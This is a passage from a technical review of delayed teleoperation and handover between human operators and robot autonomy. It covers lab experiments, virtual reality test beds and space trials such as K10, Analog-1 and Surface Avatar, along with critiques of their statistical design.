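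In the second stage, people used a steering wheel, pedals and live video to drive a one-tenth-scale car over a real 4G network. Commands took about 100 milliseconds to reach the car, and its signals took about 300 milliseconds to return. The researchers also raised the command delay to 300, 400 and 500 milliseconds. At 500 milliseconds and 1.2 metres per second, drivers without the aid finished a lane change with a wheel 10 to 15 centimetres over the line, both indoors and on a banked road. With the aid, the wheels stayed at least 20 centimetres inside the line.

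Each of these lane-change figures is an average of three trials, and some are erratic. On the banked road at low speed, unaided drivers had no margin with a 400-millisecond delay but 20 centimetres with a 500-millisecond delay. Practice or chance could explain this, but the longer delay is unlikely to have helped.

A great deal changed between the two stages besides the operator:

| | First stage | Second stage |
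|---|---|---|
| Operator | PI controller | People, number not stated |
| Link | Random delays modelled on 4G | Real 4G, with extra delay in some tests |
| Car | Simulated, full size | Physical, one-tenth scale |
| Speed | 15–130 km/h | About 2–7 km/h |
| Compared with | Other automatic controllers | Driving without the aid |

The second stage is good evidence that the aid can help real people. It doesn't show whether the PI controller was a good substitute for them, because any difference in the results could come from the car, the speed or the network. The researchers could test this by recording the real network's delays, replaying them in the simulator, and having both the controller and a group of people drive the same simulated car.

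Ding and Eskandarian also prove that the car's tracking error stays within a fixed bound whatever the delay. The proof assumes a "passive" operator, roughly one who never puts more energy into the control loop than comes out of it. Someone who over-corrects, as Pappas's experts did, might break that assumption. Tracking error measures only how closely the car follows the path its commands describe, so it would be zero for a car that perfectly followed an outdated command into a wall.

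### Delays that keep changing

Zhang and colleagues measured delays of 0.18 to 0.55 seconds on a real radio link in an industrial area, but used constant delays in their driving experiment. Delays at the low end of the measured range barely affected their drivers, while those at the high end slowed them considerably. The team's software for predicting the driver's intended path recovered about half of the lost performance at a delay of 0.6 seconds, but slightly worsened driving at 0.2 seconds. Because the delay on the real link varies, the software could alternate between helping and hindering the driver.

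Changing delays also make it harder to move and wait, because the operator no longer knows how long to wait. If commands usually take a second and nothing has happened after a second, the command may be late or lost. An operator who sends it again may make the robot repeat the movement.

Abou Allaban, Dimitrov and Padır (2018), in *A Blended Human-Robot Shared Control Framework to Handle Drift and Latency*, tested both kinds of delay. First, 12 volunteers drove a small robot around an obstacle and through a doorway while software blended its steering with theirs. Constant delays of 0.5, 1 and 2 seconds all made them slower, but only the two-second delay made them take a significantly longer route. The researchers' informal impression was that the robot was almost impossible to control under delay without the software, but they did not include this in the measured comparison.

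Then 14 volunteers drove another robot through a laboratory and a construction area where people were walking about. The robot had a faulty motion sensor and a weak wireless connection, which produced delays of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Everyone reached the goal without a collision, and the blended control made no significant difference to how long they took. This is one of the more realistic tests, but although the researchers asked the volunteers to use the screen, they could also look directly at the robot and see it without delay.

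| Experiment | People analysed | Delay | Constant during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3 | 3.5 s | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | 10 | 0–0.5 s | Yes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | 0–1 s | Yes |
| Pappas and colleagues | 3 | 1 s | Yes |
| Du and colleagues | 41 | 0–1 s for the picture | Yes |
| Baker and colleagues | 34 | 0 or 1 s | Yes, except in an optional extra run |
| Abou Allaban and colleagues, doorway | 12 | 0.5–2 s | Yes |
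| Abou Allaban and colleagues, weak link | 14 | 0.5–1.5 s | No |
| Ding and Eskandarian, real drivers | Not stated | About 0.4 s or more in total | No |

Experimenters have good reasons to keep the delay constant. Baker and colleagues did so to limit nausea. Their optional run changed the delay once, from zero to one second, but they warned participants beforehand and again when it happened. Pappas and colleagues used a simulator partly because an unpredictable radio failure would have disturbed the comparison. But operators in the field have to deal with such failures.

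### Choosing when to switch

A team at the University of Birmingham studied traded control with operators who decided when to take over. In *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016) had people drive a simulated robot through a maze and back. In one part of the maze, the researchers added noise to the robot's laser sensor, which made its automatic navigation worse. In another, they distracted the operator by asking whether each of ten pairs of drawings showed the same object from different angles.

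Each person drove once with a joystick, once by clicking destinations on a map, and once with a button that switched between the two. The order varied, and 23 people produced usable results:

| Control | Average time | Collisions per run | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick only | 430 s | 2.43 | 47.8 |
| Automatic driving to chosen points | 484 s | 0.61 | 35.2 |
| Free switching | 414 s | 0.57 | 41.4 |

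Free switching was the fastest and had about as few collisions as automatic driving. Most of the joystick collisions happened while people were looking at the drawings, when someone able to switch could have let the robot drive. However, participants rated switching as more demanding than automatic driving.

The design made it fairly clear, however, whether the person or the software should drive. The sensor noise and the drawings never came at the same time, so at least one of the two could always drive well. Both problems also came in the same places on every run, so people could learn to expect them. On a poor link, the operator's picture may freeze just as the robot's sensors fail, and then neither the person nor the software can drive well. Chiou and colleagues did not delay the link. They also compared averages over whole runs, which could hide a few dangerous seconds after a switch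 in control.

### Experts wait longer

Operators differ in when they think a robot needs help. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to watch a simulated robot explore four tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some robotics experience, and five had substantial experience. The robot eventually got stuck or made a poor choice in each tunnel. Participants could step in once per tunnel by placing a waypoint.

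Every participant watched the same recorded drive until they stepped in, so differences in timing came from the people and not the robot. Novices stepped in earlier, often as soon as the robot stalled or came near a wall, while experienced operators gave it more time to recover on its own. The simulation ended when the participant placed a waypoint, and the researchers later ran it forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot would have explored.

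The robot explored more with help from experienced or intermediate operators than it did alone, but help from novices made no significant difference. Yet novices were about as confident as the experts, averaging 7.0 out of 10 against 6.8, although only 19 of the 27 participants gave a rating. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. Its only serious mistake there came near the end, and few people recognised it.

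The evidence about experts is limited. Only five took part, and the analysis appears to treat each person's four interventions as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

Another reason patience helped was how the researchers measured success. A robot stuck in a tunnel loses time, so waiting does little harm and may avoid an unnecessary intervention. If the robot were sliding towards a drop, the novices' early reaction would be better. Delay would make waiting even riskier, because an operator who waits ten seconds to be sure starts with a picture that is already old.

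Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. That would make a problem easier to notice, but both the request and the answer would be delayed. Asking for help works best when the robot can stop and wait safely, which the move-and-wait strategy also requires.

### A few hours of driving

Controlled experiments are good at establishing causes. Each of Chiou's participants used every mode, in a varied order, so the fourfold difference in collisions between the joystick and free switching almost certainly came from the controls. Experiments also measure the size of an effect on real people, which simulated operators can't be used to do until someone has compared their behavior with that of real people.

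Experiments with people are much worse at finding rare failures. Chiou's 23 participants drove with free switching for a total of about 2.6 hours. If a dangerous takeover happened once every 100 hours on average, the chance of seeing at least one in that time would be less than 3%.

Short runs also keep people alert. Chiou's runs lasted about seven minutes and included four planned disturbances. Baker and colleagues mention boredom as a risk of supervisory control, but their participants had to respond to an arrow on the screen about every eight seconds. Someone who supervises a reliable robot may watch for hours before anything goes wrong. To measure how well that person takes over, researchers would have to let volunteers become bored first, and each long session might produce only one useful takeover.

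Mistakes also have less serious consequences in an experiment than on a mission. Chiou and colleagues offered a gift voucher for the best performance, and their driving score added ten seconds for each collision, so a driver who saved 11 seconds by scraping a wall would get a better score. On the Moon, where nobody can repair a broken wheel, the same choice would be reckless. Mission drivers would probably be more careful, but they might also hesitate longer before taking over, and an experiment with vouchers can't measure either effect.

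## Virtual reality testing and whether people behave the same in it

Virtual reality lets researchers put people in situations that would be too dangerous to stage with a real robot. A headset shows each eye a slightly different picture and redraws both as the head moves, so the wearer can judge depth, look behind a rock and take a few steps through the scene. On a screen, the same simulation appears in a fixed window, and the person moves through it with a mouse or joystick.

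Whether a headset is worth using depends on whose job the test imitates. A driver in a control room on Earth will see the Moon on a monitor, so a screen simulator can imitate that job closely, and a headset would make the test less realistic. But an astronaut clearing a stone from under a rover's wheel has to judge how close the rover is and whether it is moving, which a screen imitates poorly. *Touching the Moon* (2024) adds that blinding light, black shadows and reduced gravity make lunar work hard to rehearse on Earth. A headset can show the light and shadows, but it can't reproduce the reduced gravity.

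### Working equipment or a stand-in for the scene

Research on virtual reality and robots uses the headset in two ways. In one, the operator wears it to control a real robot. Zolotas, Wonsick and colleagues (2021), in *Motion Polytopes in Virtual Reality for Shared Control in Remote Manipulation Applications*, had people tighten bolts this way with a robot arm. The headset showed the region the arm could move through without hitting anything or straining a joint, and the software shrank that region near a bolt to guide the screwdriver in. Sheetz, Kian and colleagues, in *Comparing Human Input in RViz and Virtual Reality Interfaces*, planned to compare a headset with a standard desktop display for NASA's humanoid robot Valkyrie. They cite earlier work in which operators spent about half their time at the desktop display clicking and adjusting the view.

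In the other use, the headset replaces the scene, and the robot may not exist. The test then depends on people behaving as they would beside a real robot. Success with the first use is not evidence that they will, because people may tighten bolts well through a headset but not step back from a virtual arm as they would from a real one. The immersive waypoint experiment combined both uses, because its participants wore headsets to drive a simulated robot.

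The type of headset display can also affect the results. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction*, Tornberg, Torck and colleagues (2026) had people control a real mobile robot for ten minutes in each of several display modes. Augmented reality, which adds graphics to a view of the real room, was significantly less demanding, effortful and frustrating than full virtual reality. If mission operators will use a monitor or augmented reality, a test in full virtual reality will partly measure the effects of a display they won't use.

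### How to build the test bed

*Demonstrating HumanTHOR* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly simple virtual reality test system with three connected parts: a simulator that handles the physics and draws the rooms, separate software that runs the robot and monitors the experiment, and a headset with two hand controllers. A person and a robot search a virtual house for objects. When the robot finds something, it sends the person a picture and a message, which the person can accept or decline by pressing a button.

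A safety test should use the same robot software that will run on the real machine. Bermúdez i Badia, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Virtual Reality for Safe Testing and Development in Collaborative Robotics*, point out that one control system can drive both the virtual robot and the real one. This matters because many handover faults are in that software, and a simplified copy written for the simulator might not have them.

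Bermúdez i Badia and colleagues also suggest adding delay and noise to imitate a remote link. The program that simulates this link should sit between the robot and the operator's equipment, where it can delay or drop messages. It should not delay the headset's response to the wearer's head movements, because that would probably make people sick and would not correspond to anything on the mission.

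The last part is a log in which every component uses the same clock. For each command, it should record when the robot took the latest picture the operator had seen, when that picture appeared, when the operator acted and when the robot carried out the command. The intervals between these times are, in order, the downlink delay *D*, the thinking time *H* and the uplink delay *U*. If the clocks disagree by half a second, testers cannot tell from the log whether a command came a tenth of a second before a mode change or after it.

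*PUPPET* (2026) compares working with the same robot in person, through a flat screen and in virtual reality. Because complete records are hard to obtain, one of the results it measures is the proportion of trials with records good enough for validation.

### Real robots in a virtual city

*RealTHASC* (2023) describes a facility at Cornell University where real and virtual people and robots can take part in the same test. Ten cameras track two small wheeled robots in a laboratory to within 10 millimetres, and a game engine creates a virtual double that copies a robot's movements in a simulated city. The double's virtual camera sends pictures back to the real robot, which can use them to steer as it moves around the laboratory. A person in a headset controls a double in the same city, and purely virtual robots can join them.

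A real robot with virtual obstacles would suit tests of late commands. Without hurting anyone, a team could send a stop command too late for the robot to avoid hitting a virtual astronaut and measure how far its wheels slid.

The published demonstrations were simpler. In the first, a person directed a virtual robot and the virtual double of a real one with three gestures, for left, forward and right. Each command moved the robot half a metre and turned it back towards the person for the next gesture. Both robots carried out all ten commands, though ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. Friction and slipping wheels caused errors in the real robot's path but not in the virtual robot's.

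In the second demonstration, two real robots kept formation with a virtual leader and stayed within 10 centimetres of their planned positions. The third simulated an underwater vehicle's sonar. It included a proposal for a distant operator to check the software's identification of an object before it became final, but this was not tested with an operator.

None of the demonstrations included an added delay or free human intervention. A command took about 20 milliseconds to affect a robot, and none of the three gestures was for stopping. A team could probably add both the delay and the intervention in software, since 20 milliseconds is negligible compared with a lunar delay.

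### Scooping virtual moon dust

A University of Bristol team led by Joe Louca simulated regolith, the loose dust and rock on the Moon's surface. The team first checked the virtual dust against real material, running half the experiments in simulation and half in the laboratory, according to the university's *New realistic computer model will help robots collect Moon dust*.

The simulation was meant for model-mediated teleoperation, which *Efficient Haptic Rendering of Regolith* explains. The operator works on a local model that responds immediately, and the distant robot follows. Data from the robot normally correct the model during the task. Bristol used an open-loop version without these corrections.

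In 2024 the team tried this at a European Space Agency (ESA) site in Harwell, England. Watching only the simulation, with no camera view, they scooped virtual dust while a physical robot copied the movements in artificial regolith. The University of Bristol's *Out-of-this-world simulation key to collecting moon dust* reports that the model's predictions were accurate enough to count as effective in 100% of cases and trustworthy in 92.5%. According to Cooper in *Remote-control robots could help humanity explore the moon and Mars*, pouring was less reliable than scooping but improved when the team limited how far the scoop could tilt while carrying its load. ESA's *A helping hand for lunar exploration* (2024) describes the work as a possible early step towards virtual reality tools. In this first trial, the team tested the model and left the effect of delay on people for later.

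Louca, Vrublevskis and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Delayed Teleoperation via an Imperfect Regolith Model*, then had 26 people collect artificial regolith using delayed video alone, the video plus the virtual model, or both plus simulated touch. With the model, participants finished faster, spent less time waiting and reported 12–13% more trust. Adding touch made no significant difference.

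Louca and colleagues reasonably interpret the shorter waits as a sign of trust. But operators also wait for the video to find out whether the model was wrong. If each scoop has a 7.5% chance of a prediction that falls short of the standard for trustworthiness, ten independent scoops have a 54% chance of including at least one such prediction, and an operator who has stopped waiting may already have made the next movement. In a tray of dust, this might only spoil a sample. A useful follow-up would introduce model errors on purpose and measure how long people take to notice them.

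This second trial included delay, and people controlled the scoop themselves, so they could choose when to act. It did not test a takeover from autonomous software, and the dust did not move while people waited.

### Similar scores, different strategies

Dozens of researchers have used virtual settings, assuming that people behave much the same in them as in real ones. Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, using a task in which people and robots guarded computer servers in two university buildings. They recruited 33 people and kept the results of 28, half of whom did the task in the real buildings and half in a virtual copy, which they saw on a screen rather than through a headset.

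Two robots patrolled the server rooms and sent an alert when they detected a "hacker", who needed 30 seconds at a keyboard to take over a server. The participant could stop this by coming within a metre. The servers also kept warming up. Below 80°C, the participant could cool them from a monitoring room, but above 80°C they had to go to the server in person. The monitoring room also showed the robots' video. Each participant did three 15-minute trials. In the virtual version, participants walked at their own measured walking speed.

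The table gives the results for the final trial. The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the setting had no effect.

| Measure | Result | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping hackers out | 0.88 real, 0.91 virtual | 0.34 |
| Preventing overheating | No significant difference | 0.54 |
| Trust in the robots | No significant difference | 0.58 |
| Situation awareness | No significant difference | 0.84 |
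| Sense of being present | No significant difference | 0.35 |
| Overall workload | Higher in the real buildings | 0.046 |
| Mental demand | Higher in the virtual ones | 0.004 |
| Physical demand | Higher in the real buildings | Below 0.001 |

The difference in overall workload is weak evidence because it was not significant across all three trials. The split between mental and physical demand is much clearer, though the difference in physical demand is unsurprising because only one group had to walk.

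People also approached the task differently. In the real buildings, they mostly stayed in the monitoring room and watched the screens, while in the virtual ones they patrolled and tried to predict where the next hacker would appear, perhaps because walking took no effort. People with better situation awareness scored higher in the virtual buildings but not in the real ones. Real-world participants tended to describe the robots as tools, and one called them "glorified security cameras", while virtual participants more often called them assistants. These descriptions come from interviews, and the two researchers who sorted them knew which group each person belonged to.

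Dallas and colleagues conclude that virtual tests approximate real performance well, although people may reach the same result in different ways. For a handover, how they reach it could matter more than the score. If a robot suddenly needed help, someone at the monitors would have its video in view, while someone walking between buildings would have only an alert. Their reaction times could differ greatly even if their average scores matched.

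The scores may also differ more than they seem to. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in hacker score runs from about 9 points better in the virtual buildings to 3 points worse. If 1 is a perfect score, the real group averaged only 12 points below that, so a 9-point gap would mean the virtual test missed most of the failures.

### When the experiment fixes the timing

In *Comparing the Consistency of User Studies Conducted in Simulations and Laboratory Settings*, Hümmer, Riedelbauch and Henrich (2024) looked at the order of people's actions. Twenty-nine people assembled two structures from blocks together with a robot arm, either at a real workbench or by dragging blocks with a mouse in a browser. Hümmer and colleagues wrote each person's sequence of actions as a string of letters and grouped similar strings.

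Every strategy appeared in both settings. For one structure, 26 of the 29 people built layer by layer. For the other, people divided into three groups:

| Strategy | Browser | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Front part first | 4 | 7 |
| Rear part first | 6 | 4 |
| Alternating between them | 6 | 2 |

A quarter of the browser group started with the front part, compared with more than half of the laboratory group. A rough chi-squared test gives *p* ≈ 0.23, so chance could easily explain the difference, but the sample is too small to rule out a real one. Questionnaires on safety, workload and blocked views showed no significant differences either. Discomfort with the robot's movements came closest to significance, at *p* = 0.07.

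The experiment could not compare natural working speeds because it deliberately made them equal. Dragging a block with a mouse was faster than moving a real one, so a "traffic light" signalled when people could pick up the next block. This was a good way to isolate their choice of block, but it took away the decision of when to act, which is the main part of the task for someone taking over a moving robot.

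Hümmer and colleagues acknowledge that finding no significant difference does not prove that two settings are the same. To show that, researchers need an equivalence test, in which they choose the largest difference they can accept, *δ*, and show that the true difference lies between −*δ* and +*δ*. Hümmer and colleagues had no sound basis for choosing *δ* in an assembly task, but for a moving robot, researchers can calculate it from the robot's speed and safety margin. A rover moving at 0.2 metres per second travels 10 centimetres in half a second, so if its safety margin can absorb only 10 centimetres, *δ* for reaction time is 0.5 seconds.

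If individual results have a standard deviation of *σ*, and the two settings really are the same, the number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of showing it is about

*n* = 17*σ*²/*δ*².

With *σ* = 1 second and *δ* = 0.5 seconds, that is about 70 people per group, whereas Dallas and colleagues had 14. Showing that a 5% failure rate is the same in both settings to within 3 percentage points takes far more data, about 900 independent attempts in each.

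### Choosing a design or measuring its risk

Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *Virtual reality check*, Plomin, Schweidler and Oehme (2023) compared meeting a museum robot in person, in a headset and on a screen, and found no difference in trust or engagement. Dallas and colleagues review several more comparisons. In one, people let a robot come closer in reality than in virtual reality. In another, people on a real assembly line completed more tasks than people on a virtual one. Trust sometimes began lower in virtual reality and caught up with experience, so short and long tests could produce different results.

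In *The Role of Embodiment in Intuitive Whole-Body Teleoperation for Mobile Manipulation* (2025), people found tasks harder in simulation than with the real robot, both with a headset (*p* = 0.015) and without one (*p* < 0.0001). But they used the simulation first, so practice could explain part of the difference. The lack of sound in the simulation may also have contributed.

How much these differences matter depends on what the test is for. Suppose that in virtual reality people fail to take over in time in 2% of attempts with one display and 4% with another, while with the real robot the rates are 10% and 20%. The virtual test is enough to pick the better display, which may be all its designers wanted. But anyone who used it to judge whether that display was safe would underestimate the risk fivefold.

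In HumanTHOR, people completed 64% of their tasks alone, 73% with a robot that explored by a simple rule, and 91% with a robot that had been given every object's position. The same order would probably hold in a real house, but the experiment doesn't show that the percentages would.

Even a ranking may not carry over to a different task. In *Static Is Not Enough* (2026), Zhou, Hou and Baraka had 25 people control a robot with either a virtual reality controller or a SpaceMouse, a desktop device that moves in three dimensions. People succeeded more often with the virtual reality controller, particularly in tasks that required them to react to movement. A test with only stationary objects would have understated the difference. Tests of takeovers also need tasks in which something keeps moving, so that people cannot just move and wait.

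### What virtual reality does well and badly

The best reason to use virtual reality is that failures do no harm. A tester can let a robot arm hit someone's avatar, record how the person reacts and repeat the same accident with the next volunteer. Dallas and colleagues cite a study in which people trained in virtual reality developed better situation awareness than those trained with real robots, partly because they had seen failures that were too dangerous to stage in reality. *SIGVerse* adds that every participant can have the same light, noise and behaviour from other people, which is very hard to arrange in a real room. New scenes and robots are cheaper to program than to build.

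Virtual reality headsets distort distance and size. According to *Eye Tracking in Virtual Reality*, the eyes focus on a screen at a fixed distance however far away an object appears, and the lack of natural blur changes how large things seem. When a robot is moving, misjudging its distance also affects when people act. If a rover two metres away looks 10% closer than it is, someone who waits until the last safe moment will act 20 centimetres early. At 0.2 metres per second, that is one second early, which is enough to make a dangerous takeover look safe.

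A volunteer in light clothes may also reach a stop button sooner than an astronaut in a spacesuit could. *Using Virtual Reality to Shape Humanity's Return to the Moon* (2023) lists spacesuit constraints and communication between the crew and mission control among the things its simulation lacked. Its participants often raised the lack of communication. An astronaut who has to ask Earth who controls the rover may wait seconds for the answer.

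Nausea can affect who takes part, as it did in the immersive waypoint experiment. *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation* (2026) recruited only people with no known history of motion sickness or of nausea from short sessions in virtual reality. This is considerate, but it could exclude people who would react badly to a delayed picture. Nausea also makes it difficult to run sessions long enough to test how supervisors perform when bored. These problems are another good reason to use a monitor when testing operators who will work at one.

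The lack of danger is harder to fix, because volunteers know that the virtual robot cannot hurt anyone. Better graphics will not change that, nor will a performance payment like the $10 to $15 that Dallas and colleagues offered.

### What an adequate test would include

The following specification is a synthesis of the sources, none of which sets it out as a whole:

- Operators use the equipment planned for the mission, and the robot runs its real control software. Headsets are for people who will wear one at work or who will be near the robot.
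- Operators can send any command at any time, without a cue. This includes stopping the robot, taking over and changing its safety limits. The simulation does not pause for questions, as it did four times per trial in the server-guarding task, because a pause gives people time to catch up.
- The link replays delays and losses recorded on a real link, separately for pictures, status data and commands. It replays whole stretches, since drawing each delay at random would break up the long bad periods. Some sessions include a complete loss of signal.
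- Faults are rare and unannounced, and some sessions have none. Model checking and fuzz tests supply the dangerous moments, but the operators do not know when these will come. In some cases, the right response is to leave the software alone.
- The log records both the robot's actual state and the state on the operator's display at every command. Testers judge whether the robot's response was safe, which may not mean that it obeyed.
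- The team repeats some of the sessions with real hardware, after writing down the failure rate it expects.

Showing that the failure rate in simulation is below about 5% would take 60 successful takeovers. A session with a person might last two hours and contain one fault, so the tests would require about 120 hours of operators' time, which is practical for a space mission.

A real link for the hardware stage can be fairly easy to arrange on Earth. ESA's *ECSAT ESTEC robotics demonstration* (2025) describes how engineers in Britain used a rover in the Netherlands to collect small rock samples over a satellite link. The simulator could also use delays recorded on such a link, with extra time added for the distance to the Moon.

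The hardware sessions should use the same tasks as the virtual ones. In the 2026 experiment on delayed movement, 20 people controlled a virtual surgical robot and returned on another day to control the physical one. The basic design is good, but the task also changed from reaching for targets to moving pegs, so it is hard to separate the effect of the hardware from that of the task. Some people should also start with the hardware, so that the hardware sessions do not always benefit from earlier practice.

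HIFuzz's human tests used mostly abnormal flights, which is sensible for finding faults. But to check the simulator, a team should also take a random sample of the sessions that went well in simulation and repeat them outside it. A fault missing from the simulator will only appear in sessions like these, as it did with the drone takeoffs that failed one time in seven.

Twenty takeovers on real hardware can be enough to show that a simulator is badly wrong. Suppose the simulator gives a failure rate of 5% and the real rate is 30%. Twenty real takeovers then have an 89% chance of producing at least four failures, which would happen less than 2% of the time if the simulator were right. But if the real rate is 10%, the chance of at least four failures is only 13%, and the team would probably miss the difference.

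## Trials with astronauts and distant operators

Since the 1990s, space agencies have run trials with real operators, robots and space links. Astronauts work under conditions that can't be tested with laboratory volunteers. Fong and colleagues note that weightlessness can impair a person's manual control of a robot, and that some astronauts report "space fog", a state of disorientation and poor concentration. But these trials are hard to arrange. Bualat and colleagues give 18 months as the normal lead time for an experiment on the International Space Station, so even a long series has only a few sessions.

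### The first arms in orbit

In 1993, a German robot arm called ROTEX flew on the Space Shuttle, where both astronauts and ground controllers operated it. The ground controllers worked with a round-trip delay of five to seven seconds. Their display showed a simulated arm that responded at once, while sensors in the real gripper let it make fine corrections by itself. The ground controllers were able to catch a small floating object because a computer predicted where it would drift in the next few seconds.

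Japan's ETS-VII satellite, launched in 1997, carried a two-metre arm that operators on the ground controlled with a similar delay. They also used predicted pictures, but in one experiment they fitted a peg into a hole while feeling the contact forces about seven seconds late.

Prediction suited both arms because engineers knew the arms' surroundings in advance, and a weightless object drifts in a nearly straight line. An astronaut walking towards a rover is much harder to predict.

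### NASA's rover in California

In the summer of 2013, three astronauts on the space station took turns controlling K10, a four-wheeled rover at a NASA test site in California. *Surface Telerobotics*, by Bualat, Fong and colleagues, describes the trial, which imitated a mission to set up a radio telescope on the far side of the Moon. Chris Cassidy surveyed the site. Luca Parmitano then had the rover unroll three strips of plastic film in place of antennas, and Karen Nyberg inspected them. Each astronaut trained for an hour and worked for about two hours, with a communication delay of 0.5 to 0.75 seconds.

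The astronauts mostly used supervisory control. They started sequences of tasks that planners had written, watched a 3D display and stepped in when something went wrong. The trial's "teleoperation" mode consisted of single commands, such as a short move, so it was not teleoperation in the strict sense. The planners also staged some problems: obstacles that trapped the rover, badly aimed pictures and a low battery.

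The published analysis covers Cassidy's session. In 96 minutes, the rover carried out 11 task sequences and drove 221 metres. Cassidy spent 16% of the first half driving it out of staged traps. In the second half, loss of signal stopped work 24% of the time. Then a data connection inside the rover failed, which was not part of the test, and the session ended about ten minutes early with two sequences unfinished.

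Under supervisory control, K10 drove at an average of 40 centimetres per second. At that speed, driving 221 metres takes about nine minutes, so the rover probably stood still for around 90% of the session. Even a command sent at a random moment would usually have reached a stationary rover. This is a sensible way to run a mission, but it means the trial provides little evidence about commands that arrive during a drive.

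The astronauts answered questions at random times about what the rover was doing and would do next. *Science on the Lunar Surface Facilitated by Low Latency Telerobotics* (2017) reports that each astronaut perceived, understood and correctly anticipated the situation more than 67% of the time. That is a good result after an hour of training, but their understanding was still incomplete up to a third of the time. The figure also doesn't show whether those lapses came when the rover needed help.

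Bualat and colleagues reported a low workload and found that every intervention by the crew succeeded. But two of Cassidy's five panoramas pointed the wrong way, and Cassidy retook only one, though the other may have been good enough. A success rate for interventions doesn't count the times when an operator should have intervened but didn't, and with a moving robot those could be the most dangerous failures.

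### Touch from orbit

Europe's series of trials, METERON, began in October 2012, when Sunita Williams controlled a small prototype rover in Germany from the International Space Station. The main aim was to test a communications protocol designed for links that keep dropping out.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tried a faster link in an experiment called KONTUR-2. Bauer, Köpken and colleagues (2025), in *System Architecture and Design Considerations for the Humanoid Robot Rollin' Justin*, explain that a direct radio connection kept the delay short but limited each session to 8 to 10 minutes. Later trials used relay satellites, which give nearly continuous contact with a round-trip delay of about 0.8 seconds. The slower link is probably more useful for testing takeovers, because ten minutes is too short for an operator's attention to drift.

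In 2017 and 2018, astronauts on the International Space Station commanded Rollin' Justin, DLR's humanoid robot, which has a wheeled base and two four-fingered hands. They chose tasks, and the robot planned and carried them out. Robohub's *How do we control robots on the moon?* (2022), an article by engineers from DLR and ESA, reports that the astronauts sometimes found this limiting and wanted more direct involvement.

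The next experiment, Analog-1, gave the operator direct control. In 2019, Parmitano drove ESA's Interact rover around a hangar on an old Dutch air base and collected rocks with its arm. He used a hand-held device to move the arm and feel what it touched, in all three directions of movement and all three of rotation.

Force feedback over a delayed link can be dangerous. When the arm hits a rock, the operator does not feel it immediately and keeps pushing. The engineers' solution was to keep track of energy, which is force times speed added up over time:

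*E* = ∫*Fv dt*.

The operator's equipment measures how much energy the operator puts in and sends that figure with each movement command. The robot slows its arm whenever it would otherwise put more energy into its surroundings than the operator supplied.

Suppose the operator moves the arm through empty air at 5 centimetres per second. The hand meets almost no resistance, so *F*, and therefore *E*, is close to zero. If the arm then presses on a rock with a force of 20 newtons, continuing at that speed would take one joule every second. The operator has not supplied this energy, so the robot slows almost to a stop. Once the operator feels the rock and pushes against it, the arm can push too.

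Like the command filters on satellites, this method protects the robot without waiting for the operator. It limits how hard the arm pushes but cannot detect whether the arm is pushing on the right rock. Parmitano completed all the sampling tasks, then asked whether the robot could do more on its own.

### When automation makes more work

DLR and ESA next let the operator choose how much to automate. In the summer of 2022, the former astronaut Thomas Reiter, in the city of Catania, controlled a robot on a lava field 2,700 metres up Mount Etna. Reiter could drive with a joystick or place markers on a map for the robot to drive to by itself. The robot could also find and pick up rocks automatically.

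Reiter often used the automatic rock-picking but was less keen on the automatic driving. The engineers thought this was because placing markers took more effort than using the joystick, and concluded that more automation does not always mean less work for the astronaut. They suspected that the effect depends on trust, the quality of the automation, the feedback on the screen and the length of the delay.

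One way to see how this can happen is to count the effort of checking and recovery. Let *m* be the effort of doing a task manually, *a* the effort of giving an automatic command and watching the robot carry it out, *p* the chance that it fails, and *r* the effort of putting the failure right. Automation saves effort on average only if

*a* + *pr* < *m*.

If manual driving takes 5 units of effort, supervising takes 3 and recovering from a failure takes 20, automation saves effort only if it fails in fewer than 10% of drives. A longer delay makes manual driving harder. If the delay raised the effort of manual driving to 9 units, automation would save effort with a failure rate of up to 30%, provided that recovery did not also become harder.

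This agrees with the immersive waypoint experiment, in which delay gave automatic driving the advantage. But the evidence from Etna is thin because it comes from one person, and the engineers inferred the effort from which functions Reiter used, without reporting a measurement of workload. Contrary to the Etna finding, automatic driving helped keep workload low in the K10 trial.

The best level of automation also depends on whether the robot can wait. Jetter, Raule and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Dynamic Autonomy Through Variable Levels of Immersion and Control (MIDA-VIC)*, describe how drivers of the Mars rover Curiosity can specify how far each wheel should turn, order simple arcs, or let the rover choose its own path. The drivers can control individual wheels from another planet because the rover can stand still until the next commands arrive.

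### One astronaut, four robots

Surface Avatar, which ran from 2022 to 2025, let astronauts on the station choose how much to automate. The robots worked in a mock Martian landscape at DLR's site near Munich. The astronauts had a laptop for assigning tasks, a joystick for driving and the force-feedback device from Analog-1. The delay was again about 0.8 seconds, and the link carried 4 megabits per second in each direction.

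Samantha Cristoforetti and Jessica Watkins ran preliminary tests in 2022. In July 2023, Frank Rubio commanded three robots that took turns to collect sample tubes and place a seismometer. Lii, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Is Awesome If You Are Part of a (Robotic) Team*, call this the first time anyone had commanded a team of different robots from the station. In January 2024, Marcus Wandt's session added a trial in which robots handled the same component together.

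Wandt also had a new robot, a small four-legged one called Bert. In July 2024, Tracy Dyson and Jeanette Epps used Bert to find loose screws and pick one up with a magnet on its arm. Seidel, Schmidt and colleagues report in *Toward Space Exploration on Legs* that both succeeded, but only after about ten minutes of searching and walking and another 15 of trying to pick up a screw. The video took up to two seconds to settle after a movement, on top of the link's delay. The flat picture made depth hard to judge, and the laser pointer meant to show where the magnet would land was slightly off.

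Seidel and colleagues also saw one astronaut occasionally mix up the joystick's directions. Some automatic movements had confusing names, and it was not always clear which ones the astronaut had to command. For example, Bert sat down by itself when the magnet came on, although there was also a button for sitting down. A simulated operator would probably not have revealed these problems.

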